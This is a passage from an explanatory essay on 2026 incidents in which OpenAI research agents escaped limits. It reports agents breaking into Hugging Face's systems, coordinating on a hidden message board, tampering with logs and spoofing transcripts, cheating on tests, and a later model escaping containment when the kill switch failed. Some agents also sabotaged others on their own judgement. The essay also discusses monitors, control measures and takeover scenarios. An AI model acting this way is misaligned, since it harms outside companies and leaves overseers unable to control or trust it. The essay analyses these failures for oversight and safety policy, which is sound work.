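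People also need time to react. OpenAI now requires AI monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Severe alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At July's average rate of about seven messages a minute, the agents would exchange another 200 messages in that time. Once someone decides to stop a model, a new central system halts its output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

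Those 35 seconds matter less than the time it takes to notice a problem. The agents obtained their first Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, and they could do worse with a kind that nobody has seen.

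### Harm before release

Waymo first tests its cars on closed courses, where a mistake can't hurt the public. OpenAI's research model was at the equivalent stage in July, but it still broke into another company's systems. Early testing may be the most dangerous time for an agent, because developers don't yet know how it behaves and may switch off its safeguards to find out what it can do.

Reviewing a model just before its release would therefore have missed the July attack. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees and use by the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also evaluates models during training. These changes are sensible, but agents confined to a laboratory cannot make many of the mistakes they could make with real customers.

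### Counting failures

Regulators can learn a lot from the number of robotaxi crashes because each crash does limited harm. The number of failures by AI agents is less informative. Suppose one company's agents cause 1,000 incidents that each cost $1,000 to fix, and another's cause a single incident that costs $1 billion. The first company has 1,000 times as many incidents but has done a thousandth of the damage. Risk could even grow while the number of incidents falls, if the remaining ones are getting larger.

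It is also hard to decide what to count. The attack on Hugging Face might count as one incident or as 700, since agents shared what they had found. California says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company has made public. That number is worrying, but one loss of control could be an agent briefly contacting an outside chatbot or hundreds of agents attacking a company.

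The records may be unreliable too. Greenblatt says some of the July agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze says 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Cruise once gave regulators a false account of a crash, but its car had no part in that. Investigators of an AI incident have to consider that the agent, as well as the company, may have left something out.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and records. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, while METR will examine the company's largest training run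 of its kind. This gives outsiders much more information than a press release would, though OpenAI still controls the access. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the state and that every major AI company faces the same problem.

### A new danger or a badly run test?

The July attack can be read as showing a danger no car can pose. A robotaxi can enter a closed lane, but it can't abandon its task, break into another business and involve hundreds of other robotaxis. The agents in the attack divided up the work, shared expertise and collected access that might help the group even when it didn't help with their own tasks. They resembled the coordinated agents in Carlsmith's account of how AI could gain a decisive advantage, although they were far from powerful enough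 to take over.

The other reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly. California says in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to hack another company. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving fairly cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

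The strongest evidence for this reading comes from a test OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers use, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. If ordinary safeguards make that much difference, leaving them off explains much of what happened. But this comparison also came from test runs, and a hundredth of a risk can still be large if a company runs millions of agents. Companies also sometimes have good reason to remove safeguards, because they can't measure how dangerous a model could be if the safeguards keep it from attempting dangerous tasks.

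The two readings are compatible. OpenAI's mistakes were ordinary, but a badly configured test of a driving system would not have ended in an attack on another company's servers. The attack showed that loss of control can happen without any hatred of people or desire for power, because the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. It is weaker evidence that they would resist people over the long term, since they wrote down much of what they were doing and Hugging Face was able to stop them.

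Some agents also refused to take part. Several left the message board after describing what they saw as unethical, and others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Both responses are better than joining in, but the agents that sabotaged others were acting on their own judgement too.

### Did the warnings lead to corrections?

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, a team there saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by agents crashed one of the company's internal services. OpenAI closed a known security gap and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, but those in charge didn't know about the board or understand its importance.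 The repair didn't address the cause of the crash, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

OpenAI responded much more strongly after the attack. It paused some of the training of its latest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and postponed its largest planned training run of this kind. It called the attack a "warning shot" and accepted what it described as significant cost and delay.

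Even so, another model escaped two months later, on 20 September. This internal research model got limited internet access from an environment that should have had none, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training again and resumed on 1 October without live internet access.

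The harm in September was far smaller than in July, so the new safeguards may have helped. But the escape shows that the first round of fixes was incomplete. The incidents on US government websites are weaker evidence of this, because they became known in September but happened over the summer, and some may have come before the fixes.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company found a problem in testing and acted before customers used the model, which is how warnings ought to work. By the end of November, it was too early to judge whether the stricter methods were enough.

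Outside pressure may produce further corrections. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said when announcing the state's lawsuit that the law against building or testing dangerous things without safeguards applies to AI just as it does to cars and toys. The state wants the court to order changes as well as payment. At the federal level, the major companies have signed an agreement to develop AI responsibly, but it isn't binding. President Trump has said the country won't be "putting on brakes".

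### Will small failures come first?

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues in 2020 that gradual progress makes it less likely that AI will catch people by surprise. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a fault that could be catastrophic in a very powerful system should appear earlier in a weaker one and do less harm. People would then have a reason to study the fault and a chance to try solutions before the stakes became too high. They would not get this practice in the sudden scenario he called the "brain in a box".

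The incidents of 2026 support the first part of his argument. Agents cheated, ignored limits and cooperated without permission while people could still stop them. Researchers can now study how such a group forms using a real example with thousands of messages. The agents were also rather bad at what they were doing, getting in each other's way and spending days on a check that didn't exist.

The argument would fail if the most dangerous behaviour didn't first appear in a weaker form. An agent that waits until it can succeed, as Yudkowsky fears, wouldn't reveal itself by failing at something smaller. The July agents are little evidence either way, because they didn't wait. Developers could make this problem worse by training agents only against the misbehaviour they catch, as the directors of the imaginary taxi company did. OpenAI's effort to measure whether its monitors can still understand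 a model therefore matters as much as the number of incidents.

Small failures also help only if the right people learn from them. In May and June, OpenAI had the information, but it didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Other companies may not apply the lessons. OpenAI expects many models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. A developer that has never had a serious incident may see little reason to give up internet access or delay a release. A run of failures that end harmlessly could even persuade people that the next one will too.

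Finally, developers have to correct failures faster than agents improve. About four months passed between the first sighting of the message board and OpenAI's return to training without live internet access. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, then by the time a company has learned to contain its agents, they can complete tasks twice as long as they could when the warning came.
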